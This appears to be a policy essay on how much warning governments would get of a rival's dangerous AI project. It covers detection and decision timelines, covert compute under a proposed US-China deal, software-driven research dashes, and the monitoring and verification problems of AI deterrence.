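How much warning a government gets depends on its own speed as well as its rival's. The time it has for a response is:

Time left to act = time the project needs − time to notice it − time to assess it − time to decide

The timeline begins when the rival starts work, whether or not anyone is watching. Analysts notice the project when the first useful sign reaches them, and they finish assessing it when they judge that it is probably dangerous. Warning time is the time left after that judgment. Leaders use part of it to choose a response, and any sabotage, negotiation or defensive preparation has to fit into the rest.

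The figures in these two examples are illustrative.

| Project | Time needed | Noticed | Assessed and decided | Time left to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data center campus | 28 months | Month 4 | 5 months later | 19 months |
| Software dash at a known site | 6 months | Month 4 | 3 months later | −1 month |

In the software dash case, the government works faster but still decides a month after the rival has the capability. If it again needed three months to assess and decide, it would have two months to respond only if it noticed the dash by the end of the first month. In the campus case, an extra month or two of delay hardly matters.

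Nuclear analysts can calculate a breakout time because they know roughly how much enrichment work remains. AI analysts have to estimate how long the project will take, and that estimate is usually the least certain number in the formula.

### Building a site and training a model

The figure of 28 months for a new campus is realistic. In November 2025, Epoch AI found that the large American sites it tracked took between 1 and 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt of power capacity after construction began. Some of those times were still projections, such as xAI's plan to build its Colossus 2 site in 12 months. If a government always takes nine months to notice, assess and decide, it would have 3 months left with the fastest site and about 34 with the slowest.

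The government may also run out of time before the site is complete, because large sites open in stages. Epoch AI forecast that the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site would start in March 2026 and the last in September 2027, 18 months later. With the same gap, the 28-month campus would open its first phase in month 10, only a month after the government made its decision. Whether that matters depends on how much compute the dangerous project needs.

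Analysts may notice a data center campus before construction begins. Epoch AI puts the typical cost at about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. A company spending that much usually has to arrange financing, electricity and chip deliveries well ahead, and each of these gives an intelligence service a chance to learn of the plan.

A rival that already has a suitable site needs only the time to train the model. DeepSeek's reported chip-hours for its V3 model imply a main training run of about 54 days. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, assumes 150 days for a run with about 3,000 times as many calculations. Together, this estimate and assumption suggest that a large run takes roughly two to five months. If analysts recognized a five-month run after one month, and their government took three more months to assess it and decide what to do, one month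 of the run would remain. The developer would probably then need more time to test and deploy the model.

The first dangerous project may not begin with new construction. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, gave the end of 2028 as his median date for AI taking over AI research completely. A campus begun in December 2026 that took 28 months to build would not open until April 2029. If Kokotajlo is right, the leading project will use data centers that already exist or are under construction, and the 19 months of warning will apply mainly to states trying to catch up.

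### How long assessment and decisions take

No government has exposed a covert AI project, so there is no public record of how long a government takes to assess one. The closest evidence comes from nuclear programs, chip smuggling and tests of released models.

| Case | What analysts had | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, 2026 | The AI model itself | 7 days from release to preliminary test results |
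| First Soviet atomic test, 1949 | Radioactive debris | 17 days from collection to a nearly complete analysis |
| Syrian reactor, 2007 | Photographs taken inside the building | Less than 9 months from Washington's receiving the photographs to Israel's attack |
| Megaspeed, 2024–2025 | Trade and sales records | At least 5 months from the start of the US investigation to the end of Nvidia's sales |
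| Fordow enrichment plant, 2009 | Secret intelligence on a tunnel site | Several years from first knowledge to public exposure |

Analysts were quick when they had the object itself or a physical trace that only one event could have produced, and slower when the evidence was indirect. The Fordow figure probably overstates the time they needed, since governments may have kept quiet to keep watching. Three months still looks optimistic for a software dash, where the evidence might be one informant's account and an unexplained shift in how a company uses its chips.

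Leaders may also find it hard to interpret an assessment. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of an AI Futures proposal for a US-China agreement, compares AI with nuclear missiles. Radar stations can detect a missile launch, and both sides know it. The critique asks how well nuclear deterrence would work if the only warning of a launch came from a panel of experts, known for disagreeing, who had concluded that missiles might be in the air. AI specialists today disagree about how close AI is to improving itself, so a president could easily receive two competent briefings with opposite conclusions.

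Bureaucracy adds further delay. In an online discussion of the same proposal, one reader imagined an Indian company publishing a new training method that subtly improves its AI. In this scenario, researchers take a month to link the method to signs of scheming, and another month passes before the American regulator calls the president, who is busy with other matters. Those two months would be a third of a six-month dash.

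A government can shorten some of these delays in advance. The think tank IFP recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute that don't rely on another country's cooperation. Leaders could also agree beforehand on which evidence would trigger which response. If analysts noticed the six-month dash at month 2 and the government needed only one more month, three months would remain. That would probably require already having a source inside the laboratory, since recruiting one could take longer than the dash.

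### A hidden project under a US-China deal

The most detailed public estimate of a covert project's speed is much more reassuring. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as a proposal to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. The group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction.

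*Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, describes an agreement in which two governments jointly control the supply of new chips. They trace existing chips through customer records and move them to licensed data centers, which each side can audit. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop. The governments also limit how capable AI may become and raise that limit together.

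AI Futures estimates that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This is an 80 percent interval, and it assumes that Washington carries out its side competently. Washington might have strong suspicions well before it had proof.

The scenario has about 200 million H100e in the world at the start of 2029, so the interval corresponds to 200,000 to 2.8 million. In the branch where China cheats, its hidden project has about 500,000, or 0.25 percent. That is a third of the group's median estimate of roughly 1.5 million. That estimate doesn't account for the chance that someone detects the diversion. Alexander uses a less favorable figure of 1.5 percent for chips that escape the search, but still reports that the hidden project would need more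 than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

In a reply quoted in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, AI Futures gives three reasons for such slow progress. The hidden project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that leading laboratories had before the deal. It would struggle to use the best legal AI systems for its research, because inspectors monitor what those systems do. It would also have to stay hidden throughout. The group estimates around a 10 percent chance that such a project would develop AI at the level of top human experts before 2040 without being detected.

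A shortage of chips would also slow the project. In *AI 2027*, the leading company could finish the training run in 150 days. By a simple calculation, 500,000 H100e running at a third of their peak speed, about what DeepSeek achieved with V3, would need nearly two years for the same run.

Such a long project would also give its rivals many chances to find it. Suppose they have a 20 percent chance of discovering it each year. The chance of staying hidden would be about 6 percent for a 13-year project and 89 percent for a six-month dash. The 20 percent figure is illustrative, and the yearly chance of discovery would probably fall once the chips were installed and the staff had settled into a routine.

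### Objections to the estimate

The decade depends on a deal that governments have not made. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the scenario's individual authors give it only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. Rodriguez and Cox report odds of 5 to 20 percent for the plan or something like it. Friedman also cites the group's estimate that the deal, if made, would have a 48 percent chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years. The conditions that make the hidden project slow could therefore easily disappear before it finished.

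One reader of the scenario calculated that the hidden project would reach superintelligence in about 2044. The pause begins in 2030, only about a year before an unrestricted race would have reached superintelligence, so the reader asked why a year of work should take more than ten. AI Futures replied that compute is a main driver of progress, and the hidden project has very little of it.

That answer depends on how strongly research speed rises with compute. Suppose the leading project needs one more year and the hidden one has a thirtieth of its compute:

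Hidden project's time = 1 year × 30^a

If a is 1, halving the compute doubles the time. A smaller value means a project can make up for some of the missing chips.

| Value of a | Time the hidden project needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30 years |
| 0.75 | About 13 years |
| 0.5 | About 5.5 years |
| 0.25 | About 2.3 years |

AI Futures uses a more detailed model, but its result is close to what this formula gives at 0.75. Economists still disagree about how well researchers can substitute for compute, so five years is hard to rule out.

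A more serious objection is that a hidden project could learn new algorithms from published research. The scenario requires developers to publish nearly all their research, partly so that outsiders can check its safety. AI Futures accepts that nobody could take back a major discovery once it was public. The group therefore wants most progress to come from adding compute, which a hidden project can't copy. It also wants regulators to steer developers toward improvements that don't spread easily, such as huge collections of training tasks and designs tailored to particular hardware.

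Another reader doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. If efficiency would otherwise triple every year, ten years at half speed would still make methods about 240 times as efficient. If the hidden project could use all of those gains, its 500,000 H100e would do as much work as about 120 million H100e using 2029 methods. That is more than the roughly 100 million H100e that the scenario devotes to AI research worldwide when the deal begins. A small project probably couldn't use all the gains, because some methods help only at very large scale. Still, the warning time of more than a decade depends heavily on regulators slowing progress more than this reader expects.

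Some readers also worry about a new kind of AI, perhaps modeled on the human brain, that needs much less computing power. By one common estimate, a brain performs about as many calculations per second as a single H100, so a hidden cluster might have enough hardware for hundreds of thousands of minds. AI Futures answers that researchers have long pursued brain-like designs without success, and that sudden leaps on small amounts of compute are rare. This is a good reason to think such a discovery is unlikely in any particular year, but if a hidden project made one, the estimate of a decade would no longer apply.

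One reader thought most chips would wear out after about five years of use. That would badly hurt a hidden project that couldn't replace them, so the project might be even slower. AI Futures also thinks other governments would very likely detect a project of this size, but says its team members had differing intuitions about covert projects and remain quite uncertain.

### Estimates of a software-driven dash

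Forecasters who study software-only acceleration at a leading laboratory expect much faster progress. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* starts with a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do the coding work of the best human programmer in AI research, but faster, and cheaply enough for a laboratory to run many copies. The next milestone is an AI that matches the best human researcher. The forecast gives a 15 percent chance that both arrive together. Otherwise, it estimates that people working without AI help would need a median of four years to get from the first to the second, with an 80 percent range of 1.5 to 10 years.

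The forecast also estimates that a superhuman coder would speed up algorithmic progress fivefold. Four years of human work would then take about ten months, with a full range of under four months to two years. The real time could be shorter, because the AI would become more helpful as it improved. These figures don't allow for any increase in training compute.

Davidson and Houlden start from a later point, when AI can already do all the work of AI research. They ask how many years' worth of progress, at the recent pace, a laboratory could then make in a short period.

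| Progress at the recent pace | Chance of achieving it within 1 year | Chance of achieving it within 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | About 60% | About 40% |
| 10 years or more | About 20% | About 10% |

Recent progress came from both better software and more compute, but Davidson and Houlden hold compute constant and let only the software improve. They assume software could become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient before reaching its limits. They point out that any growth in compute during the dash would speed it up further.

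A government can use these odds to estimate how often it would be too late. Suppose three years of progress is enough to make a rival's AI dangerous, and the government needs seven months to notice, assess and decide, as in the example of the software dash. It would then be too late in at least 40 percent of cases and perhaps as many as 60 percent, depending on how many dashes take between four and seven months. If danger required ten years of progress, it would be too late in only 10 to 20 percent of cases.

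These percentages are informed guesses. When Davidson and Houlden presented the work on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that they had not stressed enough how crude their estimates were. The criticism is fair, because nobody has observed AI doing all of AI research, and a 40-page paper that combines thousands of possible inputs with equations from growth economics can make the answer look firmer than it is. Tadepalli's model, which requires both cheaper and more capable AI, produced an explosion in only about half of its simulations.

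If a dash accelerates, its early signs will be misleadingly small. Suppose a dash lasts six months and raises efficiency 256-fold through repeated doublings, each taking about 30 percent less time than the one before. By the end of month 4, when the analysts in the example first notice it, efficiency has risen only about sevenfold. The remaining 36-fold increase comes in the last two months. An analyst who measured progress at month 4 and assumed it would continue at a steady rate would overestimate the time remaining by several months.

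### Why the starting point matters so much

The two sets of estimates differ mainly because they describe projects that start with different resources.

| | AI Futures' hidden project | Davidson and Houlden's dash |
|---|---|---|
| AI at the start | Not yet able to do all AI research | Able to do all AI research |
| Compute | About 500,000 H100e out of 200 million | Whatever the laboratory already has |
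| Algorithms | Mostly public research, which governments try to slow | Improvements by its own AI researchers |
| International limits | Strict chip tracking and inspections | None |
| Speed | More than a decade to a decisive advantage | About a 60% chance of 3 years' progress within 1 year |

A person can consistently believe both, and Kokotajlo does. He expects an unrestricted race to reach superintelligence within a few years. His group's long estimate is of how much time a government might gain if strict chip tracking starts before the most dangerous research does. It is of little use for judging how much warning Washington or Beijing would get in late 2026, when neither inspects the other's data centers and a rival can run a dangerous project on its largest known site.

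The date of a deal could change the result even if both governments kept to the same rules. An AI Futures researcher wrote that hidden projects would be much more worrying if the deal began after AI had automated coding, because each side could keep copies of AI systems that were already useful for research. In the scenario, the governments act before that point, and the researcher thinks acting even earlier would be better.

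Theft could have a similar effect. A hidden project that steals the weights of an AI able to do research starts years ahead of one that has to train its own. It would still have few chips, so it could run fewer copies and experiments than the owner. But while 500,000 H100e would be small by the standards of 2029, the largest data centers of mid-2024 had only about 100,000 each. Epoch AI projected 1.4 million for Colossus 2 in 2026. For a state with stolen weights, the time left could be much closer to the length of a software dash than to a decade.

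A deal could also break down openly. If China or the United States expelled the inspectors from its licensed data centers, the other side would notice within hours. But the state breaking the deal would already have the buildings, chips and trained staff. Kokotajlo warns that after several years of growth, that state might have ten or even a hundred times as much compute as when the deal began, so a renewed race would go faster than the one the deal had stopped. For example, if the dash took three months and the other government needed one month to decide, it would have two months left, even though it had noticed on the first day.

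## What partial sight means for deterrence

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) can deter a government from a bid for AI dominance only if its rivals can recognize a forbidden project before it succeeds. They must also leave harmless projects alone, because a government that expects sabotage whatever it does gains nothing by holding back. The strength of the threat is therefore a difference:

Deterrent effect = chance of sabotage with a forbidden project − chance of sabotage without one

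Suppose a rival sabotages every project it judges to be dangerous. If it recognizes 80 percent of dangerous projects and wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless ones, starting a dangerous project instead of a harmless one raises the chance of sabotage by 70 percentage points. If it recognizes 40 percent and wrongly flags 30 percent, the chance rises by only 10 points, and a government that badly wants the AI may accept the added risk. The rival can't easily widen this gap by acting on weaker evidence, since that usually produces more false alarms as well.

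### Arnold's four objections

In his 2025 essay for AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold argues that the United States and China are both likely to make such mistakes. His first concern is that compute, chips and data centers, which Hendrycks and colleagues emphasize, may be poor guides to how close a rival is to superintelligence. In his example, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud service. The same analysts might miss a powerful new model design.

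AI could also advance faster than intelligence services can follow. MAIM depends on rivals being able to recognize a project before it is finished. A laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it, or lose control of it, before any rival understood what was happening. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of a takeoff lasting minutes, hours or days. Both governments know that a sudden breakthrough is possible, so each has reason to be afraid even when its analysts report nothing unusual.

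Arnold also objects that there are too many places to watch. He counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, plus several in allied European countries, and some have many worksites. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI-assisted verification to help once development needs less centralized computing. Arnold replies that these tools don't exist yet and may arrive only after AI has passed the critical thresholds.

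Finally, the spying that MAIM depends on could cause a crisis. With global dominance at stake, each side has strong reasons for extreme secrecy, and it is unclear whether either would tolerate the other's spies for the sake of stability. Washington and Moscow tolerated some spying during the Cold War, yet Arnold notes that botched missions still almost led to dangerous escalation. AI adds the problem that a spy sent to monitor a project can also steal from it.

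### Red lines that are hard to monitor

A deterrent threat needs a red line, a limit that triggers a response when crossed. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) sets three conditions for a good red line. A rival must be unable to get the feared AI without crossing the line, the deterring state must be able to monitor whether the rival has crossed it, and governments must be able to communicate the line clearly.

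Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research, which he calls an "intelligence recursion." MIRI objects that this is the last possible moment to react. Systems doing acceptable programming work might be only a short step from giving their owner a decisive advantage. A rival can also approach the line gradually, a tactic called salami slicing. If AI does 70 percent of a laboratory's research in one quarter and 75 percent in the next, nobody can identify the day when the level of automation became unacceptable.

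An earlier red line, based on what a model can do, has its own problems. A model trained to program well will probably get better at AI research too, whether or not its developer wants that. A foreign government has to judge a model's abilities from a distance, when even the developer can't reliably predict how good its next model will be at, for example, finding software flaws. The developer can also improve a finished model with further training and added tools.

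Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that AI development has no event as obvious as a missile launch. Even if a project operated in the open, a rival might misjudge what the project's AI could do in a war. Leaders would also need to be very confident that the danger was real, not just theoretically possible, before they acted.

The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr similarly argued that intelligence about a rival's AI is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for attacking, a view Mazarr restates in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They expected each side to study the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia," producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

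More access might not settle the matter either. The Modern War Institute article argues that superintelligence is unlikely to leave anything like the radioactive debris that exposed the first Soviet bomb. It predicts that people will recognize such an AI only gradually, so even the government that owns it may not know when it has crossed the threshold. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that analysts cannot count AI the way they count planes or missiles. Two governments could therefore draw opposite conclusions about the balance of power and go to war, each expecting to win.

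### The defense of MAIM

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, because governments that can't see each other's projects will be afraid and some may attack too early. MAIM should therefore be compared with a race that has equally poor intelligence but no agreed warnings or gradual steps of escalation. They also set MAIM the modest goal of holding off the most dangerous projects for some years while governments build something more stable.

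Hendrycks and Khoja consider the practical problem manageable for now. Frontier AI needs huge, hot data centers that are hard to put underground, and security at most laboratories is so lax that a capable state can get in. They say most projections have AI-run research taking months to years to produce superintelligence, rather than the days or weeks a critic had suggested were possible.

They also don't think a red line has to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently," and no rival has taken down the power grid to test them. Laws often use vague words such as "reasonable" and still constrain people. Governments can clarify a vague line through regular talks, and if talks fail, a small act of sabotage can serve as a warning. A state that ignores several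 warnings, fortifies its project and refuses all transparency has given its rivals good evidence of hostile intent.

Hendrycks and Khoja's best argument is their comparison with an unregulated race. They show that MAIM doesn't cause poor visibility, since abandoning it would not give any government better satellites or more agents. But they don't show that MAIM makes poor visibility less dangerous. A doctrine can change what leaders do with the same evidence, and a president who has publicly promised to sabotage dangerous projects may find it harder to wait for a second source, which is close to what the RAND researchers fear.

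Their answer on speed is too confident. A government may be able to carry out sabotage within months of deciding on it, but it must first notice the project, assess the evidence and choose a response. Those steps alone took seven months in the earlier illustration. Arnold's objection mostly disappears if AI-run research takes years, but it remains serious if the research takes four to six months.

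Hendrycks and Khoja respond to Arnold's complaint about poor measurements by proposing to watch for automated research itself instead of relying on chips. That is a better target, but it is visible mainly from inside the laboratory. Their solution therefore depends on security staying weak, and American companies are trying to strengthen it. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, one defender of MAIM conceded that limited visibility makes MAIM less stable than nuclear deterrence. The commenter thought this mattered little while security was terrible and frontier data centers were few, but said governments would eventually have to address it.

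Because there are few frontier sites, the objection about dispersed development is also much weaker, at least for the largest training runs. It still applies to algorithmic research, which a team can do on a few machines almost anywhere.

The case for vague red lines is partly right. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Mueller points out that an exact line lets an opponent know how far it can safely go. But under MAIM, a government would have to apply a vague standard to a hidden activity before the harm occurs. By contrast, everyone can see when a power grid has failed, and a court applies the word "reasonable" after hearing evidence about something that has already happened.

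Small acts of sabotage are also unreliable as messages, because the other side may not notice them. Large training runs often fail anyway, so engineers could easily mistake minor sabotage for ordinary faults. A more obvious act would be clearer but more provocative. Refusing transparency is also weak evidence of wrongdoing, since an innocent company would want to keep foreign agents away from its model weights too.

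Hendrycks and Khoja's reply to Arnold's point about spying is their least convincing. They correctly observe that intelligence services would spy on rival AI projects anyway, but this doesn't help a laboratory tell whether a spy is monitoring its progress or stealing its work.

### Acting early or waiting

A government with uncertain evidence can sabotage a project that may be harmless, or wait and risk being too late. If it had to decide immediately, it could compare the harm from each mistake. It should act only if:

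Probability of a dangerous project > A ÷ (A + B)

Here A is the harm from attacking a harmless project, and B is the extra harm from leaving a dangerous one alone. If A and B are equal, the government should act when the probability exceeds 50 percent. In the earlier example, one sighting raised the probability from 5 to 30 percent and a second raised it to 77, so the government should wait for the second. If B is four times as large as A, the threshold falls to 20 percent, and one sighting is enough.

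If leaders believe that a rival's superintelligence would be 99 times as bad as a mistaken attack, their threshold for attacking is 1 percent. That is below the 5 percent they started with, so they would attack without any evidence. Extreme fears can therefore make good intelligence irrelevant. The fear of nuclear war raises the threshold, because an attack on a harmless data center could also end in catastrophe.

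In practice, the government can usually wait for better evidence. What that costs depends on the kind of project.

| Project | Cost of waiting | Risk of acting early | Best course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large new site | Usually low during construction | Attacking an ordinary commercial data center | Keep watching and ask the other government what it is for |
| Small hidden site | Usually low, but high if it has stolen a powerful model | Attacking the wrong building | Search for independent confirmation |
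| Software progress at a known site | Possibly too late within months | Attacking a data center that also serves customers | Get inside sources before a crisis |

For a large new site, waiting is the better choice at first. Analysts have months to trace the chips and find out who will use them, and the size of the building is weak evidence of a dangerous purpose. But the government can't wait until the whole site is finished, because part of it may open much earlier.

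A small hidden site is harder to find, but its owner normally has few chips and makes slow progress. Acting early may not be possible, since a report that a project exists somewhere in China doesn't identify a building. If analysts do find the site, its concealment is some evidence of an AI project, although a military laboratory doing ordinary secret work would also be hidden.

MAIM is weakest against software progress at a known site. The government knows where the site is but not whether the research there has become dangerous, and a few weeks of delay could matter. If it attacks early, it may destroy an ordinary business. Arnold fears that this uncertainty could start a spiral in which each side wants to attack first because it expects the other to attack as soon as superintelligence seems close. Even an unjustified fear could have this effect, and Rendall and colleagues warn that it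 might make states quick to act in a crisis.

The likelihood of the spiral depends partly on how AI develops. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so that no single moment gives one country control over the others. If he is right, missing a sign does less harm and governments can wait, but waiting is much more dangerous if AI-run research suddenly accelerates. In the same RAND collection as Mueller, Sarah Kreps argues that a long period of uncertainty before human-level AI would be more dangerous than its arrival, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Her argument depends on openness, because a fast secret race would leave rivals with the same uncertainty and less time to resolve it.

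Governments may hesitate more than Arnold fears. The RAND study *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* finds that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that states are more likely to attack to preserve their own monopoly on human-level AI than to prevent a rival from getting one. Mazarr adds that neither Washington nor Beijing seems to think it is approaching a decisive moment. For now, leaders may therefore be more likely to dismiss a real warning than to attack on weak evidence.

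### Ways to make rivals easier to observe

Better observation would make this choice easier, but the measures governments could most readily adopt mainly help with projects they can already see.

| Measure | Large new sites | Small hidden sites | Software progress at known sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interference with satellites | Protects existing visibility | Helps little | Doesn't help |
| Declared sites | Gives analysts a list to check | Makes any undeclared site suspicious | Doesn't help alone |
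| Limits on visible inputs | Easy to monitor | Helps if chip counts are accurate | Helps less as algorithms improve |
| Notice of large training runs | Prevents some false alarms | Doesn't help if the owner stays silent | Misses research done without a large run |
| Inspections | Confirm what a site contains | Need a tip about where to look | Could help most, but expose the most secrets |

A promise not to interfere with satellites is probably the easiest place to start. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts how Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms control until the superpowers settled for national technical means in the early 1970s. A similar promise for AI wouldn't require either side to reveal an algorithm. It could also ban disguises, such as hiding a data center's cooling equipment inside a fake factory. But *Mechanisms to Verify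 International Agreements About AI Development* cautions that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others, so the promise would only preserve a limited view.

Declaring sites would add much more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, would have countries move their AI chips into declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor their use or confirm that they were switched off. MIRI expects large data centers to be easy to verify because intelligence agencies probably already know where they are. Smaller ones would depend more on each country's own oversight. The main benefit for an analyst is that finding a hidden cluster would be evidence of a violation, and not only of a wish for privacy.

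Limits on visible inputs would give governments a red line they could monitor. MIRI suggests drawing the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. Analysts can count factories and large sites far more easily than they can judge automated research. MIRI acknowledges that this would delay some of AI's benefits, since the same chips run ordinary services. The line would also become less useful as algorithms improved, because negotiators would have to keep lowering it until it covered sites too small to find.

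Advance notice of large training runs would cost less but also reveal less. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other before launching long-range missiles, and each could check the other's notices by detecting the launches. Checking notices about AI would be harder, but power measurements near a site might reveal an undeclared run unless its owner had evened out the site's power use. Notice would mostly prevent false alarms by explaining why a data center had suddenly become busy. A state that cheated would give no notice, and research done by AI might continue for months without a training run large enough to report.

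Inspections could reveal the most. Inspectors could visit suspected sites as well as declared ones, although *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that they may first need satellite images or public information to find the suspected ones. It also suggests that inspectors check a facility's design, as the IAEA does. Such access takes time to negotiate. The IAEA agreed on its model inspection agreement only in the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding. Once rivals agree, inspections can be frequent. The START I nuclear treaty involved hundreds in its first few years.

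Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses are so similar that telling them apart would require close inspection, which could expose algorithms, training data and military weaknesses. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognizable, for example by requiring special hardware or watermarks. This could help an observer identify AI-controlled weapons, but it would do little about automated AI research, which can begin as civilian work and become a military concern only when it succeeds.

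MIRI also finds a circular argument in MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections, but a threat against activities that nobody can observe isn't believable until the inspections exist. Governments could get around this by starting with activity that satellites may detect, such as the digging for a large underground data center. One state could tell another that it would treat such a site as a threat unless it could inspect it. That would give the first state leverage over construction, but not over new research in an existing building.

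Some alternatives to MAIM would make observation less important. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry resilient instead of trying to control the pace of progress. Mazarr combines resilience with promises not to attack and better intelligence on foreign AI. These aims can conflict because his resilience measures include hiding and dispersing parts of the AI system. If both countries did that, each would be harder to attack but also harder to observe.

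### The US-China talks of late 2026

The agreements of late 2026 gave the United States and China ways to talk about AI, but no new way to check what the other was doing. On September 25, the White House announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November. China's State Council confirmed both the next day. The statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) mention neither inspections nor notice of training runs. The "joint guardrails" that Trump described in November were no more specific.

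The incident channel could still prevent a false alarm. If an American data center failed during a crisis, Washington could ask Beijing whether it was responsible, and Beijing could quickly deny it. Officials could also ask about a suspicious construction site before deciding that it was dangerous. Even a false answer, if detailed, would give analysts more to check against their other evidence than silence would.

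Any future red line will need careful wording. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." China still used "AI" in its statement. A ban on "super intelligence" could therefore cover only systems far beyond human ability or, if the term is read as a replacement for "artificial intelligence," every chatbot.

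Voluntary commitments by American companies would be less useful to a foreign observer. Outside auditors, for example, might help Washington understand its own laboratories, but Beijing would have little reason to trust auditors the companies chose and paid, unless it could question them or check their findings itself.
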